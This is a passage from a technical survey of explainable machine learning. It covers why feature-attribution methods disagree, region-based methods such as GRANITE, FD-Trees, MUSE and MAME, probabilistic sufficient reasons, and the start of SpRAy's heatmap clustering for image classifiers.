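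Explanation methods often conflict in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom (84%) had often seen methods such as LIME and SHAP disagree about the same prediction. Most described disagreement as a difference in the top features, their order or their signs. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

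### Why correct methods give different scores

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding two features to the earlier toy model:

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

The features x₁ and x₂ have the same distributions as before. The new feature x₃ is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₄ is normally distributed with mean x₃ and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction is 6 when all four features equal 1.

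The table shows six ways to score the features of this input. A feature's pure effect is the change in the expected prediction when we reveal only that feature. Its full effect is the change when we reveal it last. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders of revealing the features.

| Effect | Replacement values | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
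| Shapley | marginal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Full | marginal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pure | conditional | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Shapley | conditional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Full | conditional | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0 |

All the scores are exact, yet x₄ is the most important feature in the first row and has no importance in the last.

The scores of x₁ and x₂ differ between methods because each method handles interactions differently. These features affect the prediction only through their product, which contributes 3. Pure effects exclude this contribution, Shapley values split it equally between the two features, and full effects assign all of it to each feature.

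Interactions between features also make explanation methods disagree about neural networks. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) explains how a language model rated the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its Shapley value and full effect were positive, because it lowered the rating on its own but raised it in combination with "bad" or "enjoyable".

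The scores of x₃ and x₄ differ because the methods use different reference distributions. A marginal method draws replacement values from the data without regard to the known features, while a conditional method draws values that tend to occur with them. If we know only that x₄ = 1, a marginal method sets x₃ to +1 half the time, but a conditional method does so 88% of the time, because x₄ is more likely to be near 1 when x₃ is +1. This raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to 0.76, which is added to x₄'s own contribution of 2. If we already know that x₃ = 1, we expect x₄ to be 1, so learning that it is 1 changes nothing and its full conditional effect is 0.

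The right distribution depends on the purpose. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that marginal methods evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs but give insight into how it works, whereas conditional methods mix the effects of dependent features. In one of Fumagalli and colleagues' simulations, four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and one of them was irrelevant. With conditional replacement values, the irrelevant feature had as large a pure effect as the others. Conditional values are also hard to generate, as Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*.

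Choosing a marginal or a conditional measure can reverse a practical conclusion. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Herbinger and colleagues found that permutation importance, a marginal measure, ranked "working day" second of ten features. Conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among inputs with similar values of the others, gave it no importance. The model relies on the feature, but a model without it could be equally accurate, because the day of the week and the holiday indicator together determine whether a day is a working day.

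### Which split removes which disagreement

As before, a split on x₂ turns the product into 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other. All six methods then give x₁ the same score and give x₂ a score of zero. The scores of x₃ and x₄ don't change.

Splitting on x₃ instead makes all six methods agree about x₃ and x₄, but they still disagree about x₁ and x₂. Within each region x₃ is constant, so x₄ no longer carries information about it, and every method gives x₄ a score of 2(x₄ − x₃) and x₃ a score of zero.

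The next table gives the squared difference between two methods, added over the four features and averaged over all inputs.

| Methods compared | No split | Split on x₂ | Split on x₃ | Both splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure, both marginal | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Conditional and marginal, both pure | 4.55 | 4.55 | 0 | 0 |

With both splits, every method gives scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 for the example input. The prediction is still 6, but the average prediction in the input's region is 3, and the scores explain only the difference between the two. The score of x₄ is zero because its value, 1, equals its average in the region.

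### What GRANITE minimises

GRANITE builds on Fumagalli and colleagues' framework and describes an explanation by three choices, which it calls operators:

- **Masking** determines what replaces the unknown features: a fixed baseline, marginal values or conditional values. The result is the expected prediction when only a set S of features is known.
- **Behaviour** determines what the method measures about these expected predictions. It can be their value for one input, their variance across inputs, or the model's loss when it uses them. This gives a number ν(S) for every set S, with losses counted as negative.
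- **Interaction** determines how the method turns these numbers into a score for feature i. The pure effect is ν({i}) − ν(∅), the full effect is ν(all features) − ν(all except i), and the partial effect is the Shapley value.

A partial dependence curve, for example, shows pure effects with marginal masking, while the ICE curves in a region together show full effects. Permutation importance measures the full effect on the loss.

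The user chooses two explanations, φ₁ and φ₂, that differ in masking or interaction. GRANITE then looks for the regions that minimise

Σ over regions of: average over inputs in the region of Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i)),

where ℓ is, for example, the square. It recalculates both explanations using reference values from the region only. The published formula doesn't weight regions by size, so a region of 20 inputs counts as much as one of 900. Taken literally, it also doubles the total when a split changes nothing. The table above weights regions by size to avoid this.

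Theorem 1 covers explanations that use the same masking but treat interactions differently. It shows that their scores for feature i differ by

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ (w₁ − w₂) Δ(S), summed over all sets S that contain i and at least one other feature.

Here Δ(S) is the part of ν that arises only from the features in S together. The weight w is 0 for pure effects, 1 divided by the number of features in S for Shapley values, and 1 for full effects. In the toy model with marginal masking, the only such term is Δ({1, 2}) = 3x₁x₂, so the scores of x₁ are 0, 1.5x₁x₂ and 3x₁x₂, respectively.

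Theorem 1 refers to interactions in ν, which can differ from those in the model f. With conditional masking, x₃ and x₄ interact in ν because they carry overlapping information, even though f only adds them. As a result, the pure conditional effect of x₄ is 2.76, while its full conditional effect is 0. Herbinger and colleagues' table for this example lists the two effects as equal, which doesn't follow from their definitions.

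Theorem 3 covers explanations that differ only in whether their masking is conditional or marginal. For a set S of known features, let w be the conditional probability of a set of replacement values divided by their marginal probability. The theorem shows that the difference between the two explanations is itself an explanation of

δ(x, S) = average of (w − 1) × f(known values, replacement values),

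with the average taken over marginal replacement values. When only x₄ = 1 is known, w is 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 for x₃ = +1 and 0.24 for x₃ = −1. This gives δ = ½ × 0.76 × 1 + ½ × (−0.76) × (−1) = 0.76, which is the gap between 2.76 and 2 in the first table. If the features are independent within a region, w is always 1 and the disagreement disappears.

### Growing the tree

GRANITE finds its regions with a decision tree:

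1. Take a sample of N inputs, typically 1,000. For each feature i, combine every input's value of i with every input's remaining features, and run the model on all N² combinations.
2. For any candidate region, select the combinations that use only its members. Averaging over the remaining features gives the pure effects, and averaging over feature i gives what is needed for the full effects.
3. Try up to 39 thresholds on each feature and keep the split with the lowest total disagreement.
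4. Repeat within each new region until the tree reaches its maximum depth, the region has fewer than 40 inputs, or the disagreement falls below a threshold α.
5. Work back up the tree and undo splits that don't reduce the total by at least α for each region they add.

GRANITE runs the model only in step 1, but this step requires dN² predictions for d features and N inputs. With ten features and 1,000 inputs, that is 10 million predictions. In Herbinger and colleagues' timing tests, this step took no more than 10 seconds even with 30 features, but the models were simple piecewise linear functions. A network that takes a millisecond per prediction and processes one input at a time would need almost three hours. The search takes time proportional to 2^depth × d² × N² × B, where B is the number of bins that define the thresholds (40 by default).

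Conditional effects require an estimate of each feature's conditional distribution. To get one, GRANITE can fit another decision tree that predicts the feature from the other features. It treats inputs in the same leaf as similar and draws replacement values only from that leaf. If a whole region lies within one of these leaves, the conditional and marginal estimates are identical by construction, even if the features still depend on each other there.

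### Earlier methods as special cases

The FD-Trees of Laberge and colleagues minimise disagreements caused by interactions. FD stands for functional decomposition, which writes a model as a sum of single-feature curves and interaction terms. One FD-Tree provides regions for partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance. It can minimise either the disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance, or the error from approximating the model by the sum of its single-feature curves. REPID and GADGET also fit GRANITE's scheme, and Laberge and colleagues prove that the partial dependence version of GADGET is a kind of FD-Tree.

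Laberge and colleagues trained random forests on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Every FD-Tree for these forests first separated married from unmarried people. In both groups, being young lowered the prediction relative to the group's average, but more so for married people. Old age lowered it for married people and raised it for unmarried people.

Herbinger and colleagues also place Meng and colleagues' CohEx method in this family. CohEx clusters SHAP values to minimise their squared distance from the cluster average. Herbinger and colleagues interpret this as reducing the disagreement between partial and pure effects, but this interpretation is only approximate. In the model f = x₁, partial and pure effects are identical because there are no interactions. The SHAP values still vary with x₁, so CohEx would lower its objective by splitting the inputs into groups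 with low and high x₁.

In *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) use transformation trees to address dependence between features. They grow a separate tree for each feature, using the other features to define subgroups where that feature depends less on them. An analyst can then use ordinary permutation importance and partial dependence curves within each subgroup. Herbinger and colleagues point out that this grouping directly aligns conditional with marginal permutation importance, but aligns the conditional and marginal versions of a partial dependence curve only if the feature becomes fully independent of the others.

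### Results for bicycle rentals

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. They found the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without a split. The table gives the results for a neural network, averaged over five runs.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
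|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Full and pure effects on the loss | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Conditional and marginal versions of partial dependence | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | 21% | 9% | 2% |

A tree of depth 1 has at most two regions, and one of depth 3 has at most eight. Gradient-boosted trees and random forests gave similar results, so the method doesn't depend on smooth predictions. If the differences are squared, as in the toy example, a remaining disagreement of 3% means the typical gap between an ICE curve and its average is still about 17% of its original size.

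The percentages are also based on numerical distances between explanations, but nearly all of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees considered scores from different methods not directly comparable and looked at rankings and signs instead. Two explanations can be numerically close and still rank two features of similar importance in opposite orders. Laberge and colleagues chose numerical distances because theoretical guarantees for rankings are extremely difficult to obtain.

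Each row of the table requires its own tree, and the trees can produce different subpopulations. For the gradient-boosted model, aligning ICE curves with partial dependence produced regions based on working day and hour. All the curves were flat in the early morning of working days, a pattern that was not visible in the curves for the whole dataset. Aligning the conditional and marginal versions of partial dependence produced regions based on hour and temperature.

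Aligning the two kinds of permutation importance resolved their conflict over "working day" only by making the feature unimportant in both. GRANITE had used it to define the regions, so it hardly varied within them, like x₂ in the toy model.

### Agreement and faithfulness

Laberge and colleagues argue that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance are trustworthy only when they agree. Their theory supports this in an ideal case, where the features in a region are independent and the local versions of these explanations agree perfectly. The model then has no interactions in that region and is exactly a constant plus one curve per feature, so the curves describe everything it computes there. In the toy region where x₂ and x₃ are both +1, for example, f is 3x₁ + 2x₄ + 1.

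Partial agreement is weaker evidence, because disagreement also falls when all the explanation scores shrink. This usually happens within a region, where predictions vary less than across the whole dataset. Laberge and colleagues found that even trees with random splits consistently reduced disagreement.

They therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and ordinary regression trees on 60 random forests and gradient-boosted models across six datasets. Regression trees group inputs with similar predictions, which makes explanations as small as possible. They did produce the smallest explanations, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more, so removing interactions reduces disagreement beyond what smaller explanations alone achieve. Herbinger and colleagues reported no such baseline for the neural network, so their percentages don't show how much of the fall from 100% to 3%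 a random tree would also have achieved.

The toy model shows how low disagreement can mislead. Suppose the rules can use x₁ but not x₂. Splitting at x₁ = 0 reduces the disagreement between full and pure effects from 18 to 6.5, and cutting x₁ into narrower bands brings it close to zero. Yet the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat in every band, while the ICE curves still have slopes of +3 and −3. The methods nearly agree because x₁ hardly varies within a band, and a reader would wrongly conclude that changing x₁ has no effect. Adding up the curves would still reproduce the predictions well. An analyst can detect the problem by comparing each feature's disagreement with the size of its full effects in the same region. For x₁ the two are equal, so the flat curve captures none of its effect.

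GRANITE would avoid this problem by splitting on x₂ if that feature were available. But a dataset may lack the feature that separates two kinds of behaviour.

Evidence from outside the explanations is more informative. For example, an analyst can set the top-ranked features to zero and measure how much the model's error grows, as in the comparison of R-LOCO with FD-Trees described earlier. Agreement between methods doesn't by itself improve their results on such a test.

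Disagreement can also be useful. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes more agreement is better, although other researchers have used disagreement to detect irregularities in models and data. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays rules from a random forest next to SHAP and LIME scores so that experts can investigate contradictions between them. Three specialists who tried it found that it helped them avoid trusting predictions too much. An analyst can use GRANITE similarly by examining the original disagreement before splitting the input space to remove it, since the chosen splits help show where the disagreement came from.

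### Smooth effects, memory and other data

Like GADGET, GRANITE needs many regions when interactions are smooth. It can use fewer if it removes only the interactions that involve three or more features and leaves those between pairs. Herbinger and colleagues used this option on a neural network that predicts how far the tip of a simulated robot arm is from a target, based on eight features. Removing all interactions took eight regions, and therefore 64 separate curves. Allowing pairwise interactions reduced this to four regions. In two of them, the interaction between two of the features had opposite signs, which a single plot for the whole dataset would have averaged out. However, the reader has to interpret surfaces as well as curves, and the explanation methods still disagreed somewhat in the other two regions.

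Memory is another limit, because the tables from step 1 grow with the square of the number of inputs. For ten features and 1,000 inputs, they take about 80 megabytes at standard precision. For all 14,000 training inputs in the bicycle data, they would take about 16 gigabytes. Sampling solves the memory problem but can miss small subpopulations. A group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 10 inputs to a sample of 1,000, fewer than the 20 that GRANITE requires in a region by default.

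GRANITE also can't resolve every conflict that data scientists report. Fumagalli and colleagues' framework only partly covers LIME and some gradient-based methods, so aligning pure and full effects doesn't guarantee that LIME will agree with either.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE only to tabular data, though they suggest extending it to visual concepts and time series. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) group features, such as patches of pixels, instead of inputs, an approach that also works for images. They prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements, both among explanation methods and among faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, one explanation is best on every metric. In the toy model, grouping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ makes all six methods agree without any split. The groups' scores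 are 3x₁x₂ and x₃ + 2x₄ for every input. But unlike the regions, the first group's score doesn't show that raising x₁ increases some predictions and decreases others.

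## Approximating the network with rules or small models in each region

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short set of rules or a linear formula, trained to reproduce a network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. A single surrogate for all inputs has the same weakness as a single feature ranking, because a simple model can't match a network that behaves differently in different parts of the data. Researchers therefore fit a separate surrogate in each region, or build one rule set in which some conditions define the subpopulations.

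### Fidelity, coverage, overlap and size

Four measures describe how well a rule set copies a network and how easy it is to read:

- Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the rules give the same output as the network. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the true outcomes.
- Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy at least one rule. The other inputs get a default output.
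- Overlap counts how often an input satisfies more than one rule, which leaves the reader with competing reasons for one prediction.
- Size is the number of rules, or the number of conditions in them.

A surrogate's high overall fidelity can hide low fidelity in a small group. Suppose a network approves or rejects 1,000 loan applicants, 50 of them self-employed. The network rejects most self-employed applicants regardless of income, but the surrogate uses only income.

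| Applicants | Number | Same output as the network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 950 | 940 | 98.9% |
| Self-employed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The surrogate fails to match the network's predictions for 80% of the self-employed applicants. With 95% overall fidelity, it could fail to match them for every member of any group that makes up 5% of the data. Guaranteeing 90% fidelity in every such group would require 99.5% overall fidelity. High coverage doesn't help, since a rule about income can apply to the self-employed and still fail to match the network's predictions for them.

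In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured gaps in fidelity between groups on four datasets and found that they varied widely. For a neural network that predicts who passes the bar exam, LIME's fidelity in the worst of five racial groups was 21.4 percentage points below average. The shortfall was 11.5 points for a decision tree and 13.5 for a model that adds up one curve per feature. For networks that predict deaths in intensive care or reoffending, none of these shortfalls exceeded 1.2 points.

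The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. On census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the group with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average, so it must make up about two-thirds of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that these errors can change how fair a network looks. Suppose the network approves 70% of salaried and 20% of self-employed applicants. If the surrogate approves 70% of the salaried but all of the self-employed, it makes a 50-point disadvantage for the self-employed look like a 30-point advantage. Retraining LIME with more weight on the inputs it had got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the decision tree's training data mostly didn't help.

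### Rules about features the user chooses

A doctor may want to know how a network treats smokers who don't exercise, even if an automatic method would divide the patients by age. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which lets the doctor choose that group. MUSE uses rules with two levels. An outer condition, such as "smokes and doesn't exercise", defines a region, and inner rules describe the network's predictions there. If an input satisfies several rules, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the network most often. If an input satisfies none, MUSE assigns it the network's most common prediction for inputs that no rule covers.

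MUSE looks for the rule set R with the highest score:

score(R) = λ₁(P − conditions) + λ₂(O − shared features) + λ₃(Q − overlap) + λ₄(covered inputs) + λ₅(F − disagreements)

"Shared features" counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule, and "disagreements" counts inputs on which a rule contradicts the network. The constants P, O, Q and F are upper limits that keep every term from going below zero, and the weights λ balance the terms. In the experiments, a rule set could have at most 20 rules and 5 regions.

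The search works as follows:

1. List the combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the inputs.
2. If the user has named some features, allow only those features in the outer conditions.
3. Start with the best single rule, then delete or exchange rules as long as this raises the score by a minimum factor.
4. Repeat the search on the unused rules, and keep the best of the four results.

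Lakkaraju and colleagues show that MUSE's rule set scores at least about a fifth as high as the best possible one, but the constants in the score make this guarantee nearly useless. With 100 candidate combinations at each level and equal weights, a rule set with no rules at all reaches more than 99.99% of the best score. The evidence for MUSE therefore has to come from experiments. The 1% threshold also prevents any smaller subpopulation from having its own region.

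The main experiment tested MUSE and other methods on a five-layer network that diagnoses depression, using records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. MUSE's rules covered 95% to 98% of the inputs with little overlap. For the same number of rules, Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), an older method with a single level of rules, had about the same fidelity as MUSE. At 80% fidelity, the rules still disagree with the network for about one patient in five, and the published results don't break this figure down by region.

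In a user study, 33 people each answered five questions about the model's behaviour, using rules from one of three methods. Another 11 people saw MUSE rules built around the features in the question.

| Rules | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, features in the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE, automatic regions | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
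| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If the first 33 people were split evenly, the three methods differ by only three correct answers out of 55 at each step. The differences in time are more convincing. However, an answer counted as correct if it followed from the rules, whether or not the network behaved that way, so the study tests how readable the rules are, not how faithful they are to the network.

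Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) also tried fitting a separate linear model in each region instead of rules, in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, a forerunner of MUSE. *Incremental XAI* (2024) argues that MUSE may use different features in each region, so the reader has to remember several unrelated explanations. It proposes explaining the largest region first and describing the others by how they differ from it.

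### A hierarchy from single inputs to the whole population

MUSE produces one set of regions, whereas *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (MAME; Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) builds a tree of explanations. Each leaf explains one input, the root explains the whole dataset, and the levels in between explain groups of inputs.

MAME gives every input i its own linear model with weights θᵢ, and chooses all the weights together to minimise

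Σᵢ [ error of θᵢ on altered copies of input i + αᵢ × (sum of the absolute weights) ] + β Σ wᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

The error term keeps each linear model close to the network near its input. The α term pushes small weights to zero, which leaves fewer features to read. The β term penalises differences between the explanations of linked inputs, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. When β is 0, each input keeps its own LIME explanation. As β grows, explanations merge until only one is left.

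Consider three inputs, all linked to each other, and a single feature. The network's local slopes are 3, 2.8 and −3. If we leave out the α term and give each input's error the same weight, the solutions are:

| β | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.8 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −1 |
| 3.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The two similar inputs merge at β = 0.2, and the third joins them at β = 3.93. The penalty also pulls the slopes towards each other before they merge, so MAME refits a linear model to each finished group, which gives the pair a slope of 2.9. The slope at the root is 0.93, which does not fit any of the three inputs.

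Solving the problem from scratch for every β would be slow, so MAME starts with a tiny β, raises it by about 1% at a time, and makes only one round of updates at each step, starting from the previous solution. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the resulting solutions approach the exact ones as the steps shrink. A new input gets the explanation of the nearest training input.

The links limit which groups MAME can form. In the benchmark tests, each input was linked only to the inputs with the next higher and next lower predictions. Explanations merge only along links, so every group covers an unbroken range of predictions. In the toy model f = 3x₁x₂, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same prediction but opposite slopes. With these links, MAME could not divide the data into the halves x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1, because inputs from the two halves alternate when ordered by prediction.

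Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with SP-LIME and with "Two Step", which computes LIME explanations and then merges them without checking them against the network. They measured how well each explanation predicts the change in the network's output between a baseline and a new input. For neural networks on five datasets, MAME's squared error was on average 34% lower than SP-LIME's but only 8% lower than Two Step's. The errors were still large. On credit data, MAME's average squared error was 0.10, or a typical error of about 0.3 in a predicted probability. These figures also average over all levels of the tree, so they don't measure the accuracy of an explanation with a particular number of groups, such as four.

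A study with 30 data scientists tested explanations that divided loan applicants into four groups. Participants saw explanations from one method, matched ten applicants to the groups, and guessed the probability of repayment that a random forest had predicted. They matched 7.5 applicants correctly on average with MAME, 2.9 with SP-LIME, and 0.7 with Two Step. Random guessing would give 2.5, so participants using Two Step did worse than chance. The typical error in the guessed probability was about 0.18 with MAME and 0.33 with the other two. Unlike the MUSE study, this one compared people's answers with the actual model.

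Researchers also used MAME to explain a seven-layer network that predicts failures of oil-well pumps. An expert noticed that two of the four groups at one level contained the same type of pump from different manufacturers. In a second run, the researchers linked pumps from similar manufacturers. MAME's groups then matched the manufacturers exactly, while Two Step's groups mixed manufacturers. This shows that MAME can use expert knowledge, but only the first run suggests that it can also find something new.

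### Sets of features that settle the prediction

Some explanations identify features that are enough to determine the network's outputs, instead of approximating those outputs with rules or linear models. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, find small sets of features that lead to the same decision when all the others are missing, then cluster these sets across many inputs to reveal general patterns.

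A global sufficient reason is one set of features that does this for every input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that such a set often includes nearly all the features. If changing a feature alters the prediction for even one input, the set has to include it. For the two-formula function with the switch x₆, a global sufficient reason would contain every feature except the useless x₅, although only two features and the switch matter for any one input.

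The probabilistic version relaxes this requirement. The relevance of a set of features K is the probability that the network gives the same label to a random input and to a second input drawn at random from those with the same values for the features in K. A user can ask for the smallest set with a relevance of at least 90%, for example, or for the most relevant set of three features. The values of the features in K divide the inputs into regions, and relevance measures how uniform the predictions are within them.

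For example, a model might have three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its prediction equals x₁ when x₃ = 0 and x₂ when x₃ = 1.

| Features in K | Relevance | For inputs with x₃ = 0 | For inputs with x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
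| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like fidelity, relevance is an average, so it can hide differences between regions. The set {x₁, x₃} determines every prediction when x₃ = 0, but does no better than chance when x₃ = 1. Several sets can also tie for best, as they do here, where any two of the three features have a relevance of 0.75. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

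### What it costs to compute them

These sets are easier to find for a whole population than for one input. Adding a feature to K never lowers its global relevance, because dividing a region further can't make the predictions less uniform on average. But adding a feature can lower the relevance for a single input, such as (1, 0, 0), whose prediction is 1. If we know only that x₁ = 1, the probability of a prediction of 1 is 0.75. If we also know that x₂ = 0, the probability falls to 0.5.

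Bassan and colleagues use this difference to find global explanations. Their procedure starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers relevance the least, stopping when any further removal would bring relevance below the threshold. Since removing a feature never raises relevance, no smaller subset of the result can meet the threshold. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. The same task for a single prediction is NP-hard, even for decision trees when the features are independent.

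The result may still be larger than some entirely different set. To approximate the smallest set, Bassan and colleagues start with no features and add the most helpful one at each step. They give a bound on the size of the result, assuming the features are independent. However, their proof treats a feature as redundant if it adds no relevance by itself. The switch x₃ in the table is a counterexample because it adds nothing alone but raises the relevance of {x₁, x₂} from 0.75 to 1.

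Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, address such combinations. They write the network as a sum of terms, each with a coefficient and one or more features. If we code 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the example becomes

f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃

They prove that the relevance of K is (1 + s)/2, where s is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in K. For {x₁, x₃}, those terms are ½x₁ and ½x₁x₃, so the relevance is (1 + ¼ + ¼)/2 = 0.75, as in the table.

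Their algorithm queries the network to estimate the large coefficients, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to k remaining features. With high probability, the relevance of the result is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The method requires features with a limited number of values and assumes that they are independent. It also needs many queries, and for features with two values, raising k by one roughly quadruples the number.

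In one synthetic test, a distracting feature helped by itself, while the other features helped only as a complete group. The new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time picked the distracting feature and got stuck in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed at least three features.

The advantage was much smaller on real data. Koriche and Bounia trained small neural networks on nine tasks with 8 to 20 features each, and looked for sets of one to five features. Their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy method. But the greedy method came within 0.018 of the best relevance in every reported run. For sets of five features, their algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes on the datasets with reported times, while the greedy method took less than a second. The guarantee was also weak, because the tolerance was 0.35 and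 relevance for two classes can only range from 0.5 to 1.

One of the tasks was to predict reoffending from records of US defendants. The best three tests, with a relevance of 0.862, were whether the person is over 31, has more than two prior offences, and is under 25. A rule set that gives each region its most common prediction would therefore have a fidelity of between 86% and 93%. The example also shows a problem with assuming that features are independent. The three tests define eight regions, and the calculation includes two that are impossible because the people in them would be both over 31 and under 25.

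### Matching the outputs with the wrong features

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

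Even perfect fidelity doesn't answer this objection. Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps for SHAP when it used all the features, because its scores add up to the network's prediction by construction. But in the two-formula example, two features that the model had switched off still received credit, even though the scores added up to exactly 0.60.

Checking fidelity in each region answers part of the objection, provided the regions separate the features in question. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than two prior offences, a surrogate flags everyone in group A, and each group has 500 people.

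| | More than two offences | Two or fewer offences |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 people, fidelity 100% | 50 people, fidelity 0% |
| Group B | 50 people, fidelity 0% | 450 people, fidelity 100% |

The surrogate's fidelity is 90% overall, within each group, and within each column. An analyst can see that it uses the wrong feature only by checking each combination of the two features. This requires the analyst to already suspect the right feature and to have enough people in the unusual combinations.

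If everyone in group A had more than two offences and nobody in group B did, the surrogate would match the model perfectly in every region of the data. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to query the model on artificial inputs, changing the group while keeping the number of offences fixed, as an ICE curve does. This would change the surrogate's output but not the model's.

Rudin recommends avoiding black-box models. She argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, simple models are often as accurate as neural networks, and cites a three-rule model that uses age and past crimes to predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. If a few rules per region match a network almost perfectly, an organisation could make its decisions with the rules instead of the network.

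## Finding groups of image predictions from heatmaps

The same pixel may fall on a horse in one photograph and on the sky in the next, unlike the blood pressure column in a table of patients, which means the same thing in every row. Averages and rules for single pixels are therefore of little use. Methods for images still cluster similar attributions, but a person then has to look at the pictures in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

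Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find groups of image predictions from heatmaps across whole datasets. They mainly wanted to find shortcuts, which they call "Clever Hans" behaviour after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Someone who inspects heatmaps one at a time may miss a shortcut that affects only a small share of the images.

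### From heatmaps to a graph

SpRAy usually examines one class at a time. It first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every image in the class, with one score per pixel. A 227 × 227 image has 51,529 scores. SpRAy adds up the scores within each square of a coarse grid, typically 20 × 20, which leaves 400 numbers.

Shrinking the heatmaps reduces computing time and makes small shifts matter less. If two heatmaps each have a score of 1 at a single, different pixel and zeros elsewhere, the straight-line distance between them is √2, whether the pixels are neighbours or lie in opposite corners. On the coarse grid, each square is about 11 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels usually fall in the same square and the distance drops to zero, while for opposite corners it stays at √2. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

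The next step turns the heatmaps into a graph. SpRAy links each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, where k is roughly the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise. W is the table of these numbers, and D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph's Laplacian is

L = D − W

A number λ is an eigenvalue of L if Lv = λv for some list v, not all zeros, that gives each heatmap one number. The eigenvalues reveal groups because

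vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all pairs of heatmaps.

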